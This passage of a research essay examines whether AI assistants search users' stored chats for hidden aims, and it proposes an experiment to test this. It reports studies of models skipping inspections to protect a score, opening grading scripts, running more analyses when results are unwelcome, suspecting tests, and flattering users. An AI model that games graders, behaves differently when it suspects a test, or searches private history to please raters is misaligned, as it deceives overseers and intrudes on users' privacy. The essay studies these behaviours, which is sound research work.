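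The drop in o3's rate from 100% to 40% meets the numerical part of the test, because the evidence was equally useful in both conditions. Whether the drop was strategic depends on the task. The prompt gave the model a score to consider, so protecting that score was arguably part of the task. The models were also explicitly offered the choice to inspect or skip, whereas an assistant in an ordinary chat has to start a search without being offered the choice.

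None of the reasons the models gave for skipping an inspection were classified as strategic ignorance. This is weak evidence that the models weren't avoiding information strategically, partly because the classification gave priority to cost-benefit comparisons, and every prompt supplied the numbers to make one.

There is also evidence that models often read records without considering the consequences. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests five models on 60 puzzles in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time to change an event. The agent cannot change anything it has read about, so in half the puzzles it should leave one record unread. DeepSeek Flash read that record in 4% of runs, and the other four models read it in 28% to 72%.

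Three of those four models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, seemed to understand the rule, since they rarely expected a blocked change to work. Their rates fell to 6% or less when every record carried a reminder that reading it could make some changes impossible, but the reminder didn't help GPT-4o-mini. Models that damage their own chances by reading are probably acting from habit, but the reminder's effect shows that they can plan what to read when something prompts them to.

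Inattention can also look like avoidance. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions where agents would come across them. In more than 96% of the cases where agents on a software benchmark saw a solution and didn't use it, they didn't mention it in their reasoning either. By analogy, an assistant that sees an old chat about bread and then suggests wheat pasta may not have registered the chat.

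The best hint of motivated searching comes from an experiment on data analysis. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents 20,000 invented health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Only the exposure's label varied. It was either alcohol, which the agents already considered a likely cause, or COVID-19 vaccination, which they didn't. After running the correct analysis, which showed harm, all four agents ran more further commands for vaccination than for alcohol. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4.5 for vaccination and 1.1 for alcohol.

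Yang then changed the data so that the correct analysis showed no harm. Three of the four agents now ran more commands for alcohol, as if they kept going when a result was unwelcome. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 1.65 against 1.52 commands for Claude, and Yang calls the evidence suggestive. The evidence also concerns the models' own beliefs, so the equivalent in chat search would be a model that doubts a user's claim to have coeliac disease and keeps looking for a chat in which they ate bread without trouble.

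### Searching for signs of a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a conversation looks like a test. *SayDo* (2026) examined models that control robots. Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, it found such suspicions in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes with continuous control. Most of these suspicions came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents into conflicts between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. In about a quarter of the roles, the agent treated the situation as constructed, and most of those agents reasoned about what the situation was meant to test.

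A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards doesn't reveal what it recognised when it first replied.

It is unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the paper found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected that it was in a simulation and that the correct response might be to refuse, then guessed that it was supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it.

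A user's stored history could help a model decide whether it is being tested. Real chats accumulate over years and include abandoned projects and repeated questions, while a test account may have no history or an unusually neat one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the environment, such as unrealistic tool results. Stored history would be part of the environment. A model looking for clues might search for the user's oldest chats even when answering an unrelated question, such as one about dinner.

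These studies show that models can suspect they are being tested, but none reports a model retrieving private data to find out.

### Whether relevance training is enough

A sceptic could attribute all of these searches to training that taught models to look for useful information. Some products have clearly learned to do this. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 400 questions, some about common knowledge and some about news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched the web for over 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions, often declining to answer instead. Poor judgement about when to search explains that result without any hidden aim.

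On this view, the agents in Xiao and Yu's experiment repeated the user's words because those words usually make good search terms. The model o3 skipped inspections because the prompt put points at risk, and it opened grading scripts because they determined whether its code passed. The models in Jain and colleagues' study never searched.

For stored history, the sceptic's explanation, that models search for what is relevant, is the better one at present, since nobody seems to have measured a model's searches under an incentive. But relevance can't explain why the late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed about the grader, because the task hadn't changed. The explanation is also useful only if "relevant" means relevant to what the user asked. If it can also mean relevant to getting a good score, the explanation covers every possible search and predicts nothing.

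### How user approval could reward it

The main reason for concern is how models are trained. Jain and colleagues note that researchers often attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences, since people prefer replies that affirm them. When training rewards an answer, it can also reinforce the tool calls that led to it.

Suppose users approve of 60% of neutral answers to a disputed question and 70% of answers that lean towards their own opinion. A model that searches for the user's opinion before answering can lean towards it more often. Training on user approval would make such searches more common, even if no developer intended it. Raters who see only the answers would have no reason to object.

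Researchers are developing this kind of training for memory. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) aims to learn human preferences about how assistants use memories, and generates replies with conservative, ordinary and aggressive personalisation. Under the conservative instructions, a generic answer is better than one that forces in unrelated personal details.

If people prefer the conservative replies, training on their approval could teach the model restraint. But the model writes these replies after it has received the memories, so raters aren't directly judging the decision to search. A developer could reduce the risk by showing raters the queries as well as the answers, and by penalising searches the request didn't need.

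### A proposed experiment

The missing experiment would be fairly simple because it only has to record whether the model searches and what it searches for. Software can stop each run as soon as the model outputs a tool call, so the model never reads a private chat.

To test whether models search to please users, researchers could write 400 requests about disputed questions, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Each request would go to the model twice, in separate conversations with the same instructions and search tool. In one version, the context would mention that the user will rate the answer. In the other, it would contain an equally long but unimportant sentence. Suppose these were the results (the numbers are invented):

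| Version | Requests | Runs with a search of old chats | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimportant sentence | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| User will rate the answer | 400 | 168 | 42% |

The difference is 12 points, with a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70/400 + 0.42 × 0.58/400), or about 3.4 points. The 95% interval is about 5 to 19 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

That calculation treats the two versions as separate groups. Because each request appears in both versions, researchers could instead compare the results in pairs. If 78 requests led to a search in both versions, 90 only with the rating and 42 only without it, the interval would narrow to about 6.5 to 17.5 points.

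To rule out relevance as the reason for a search, people who don't know the purpose of the experiment should first judge whether each request needs the user's history. *PReMind* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that answer questions about images, has suitable labels for requests that depend on a personal fact, requests that don't, and requests for which memory may inform the answer but doesn't determine it. The main comparison should use only requests that don't need the history. A smaller set of requests that do need it, such as "What did we decide about the boiler?", would check that the model can use the tool. The model should search the history in response to nearly all of these in both versions.

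The model might treat the mention of a rating as an instruction to try harder. To rule this out, researchers could add a version in which a fact-checker will rate the answer for accuracy, and also give the model a web search tool.

| Explanation | If the user will rate | If a fact-checker will rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, habit or random error | No change | No change |
| Trying harder | More searches of every kind | More searches of every kind |
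| Pleasing the user | More searches for the user's opinions | No increase in searches for opinions |

Another version could instruct the model to search old chats only if it needs them to answer accurately. If the 12-point difference remained, instruction-following would be a poor explanation for it.

The researchers would have to decide what counts as a search for opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes users who state an opinion from users who reveal only an identity, from which a model might guess the opinion. If a model searches for the user's religion before answering a question about abortion, that should probably count.

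A follow-up could use invented histories, let the searches finish, and test whether the answers move towards the opinions found. It would need to control for the effect of extra text, since Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations made some models more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares the user's own profile with a dissimilar person's, and the same comparison would work as the control.

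A sentence about ratings in a prompt may look to the model like part of a test, which is partly why Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models. They also gave the grader and the other party opposite preferences, because a model told only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. A retrieval experiment could teach one copy of a model that graders reward personal details and users dislike them, and teach another copy the reverse. If the first copy searched old chats more often, it would probably be doing so to please the grader. Outsiders could run this experiment on openly available models, but they would need a company's help to test its private ones.

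Testing for other aims requires different incentives. To test whether the assistant avoids finding information that would oblige it to act, researchers could state in the context that it must refer the user to a doctor if it finds a health condition, then check whether it searches less. Tafveez's results suggest varying that duty separately from the effort of searching and any threat to the task. To test whether the assistant acts differently when it recognizes a test, researchers could vary how realistic the conversation is and count searches unrelated to the request.

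Four hundred requests per version would be enough to detect a difference of 12 percentage points, but researchers could easily miss a small one. They would need about 3,800 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 33%. A company could collect that many quickly by randomly varying whether the model's context mentions the app's rating buttons, and it would need to keep only the counts.
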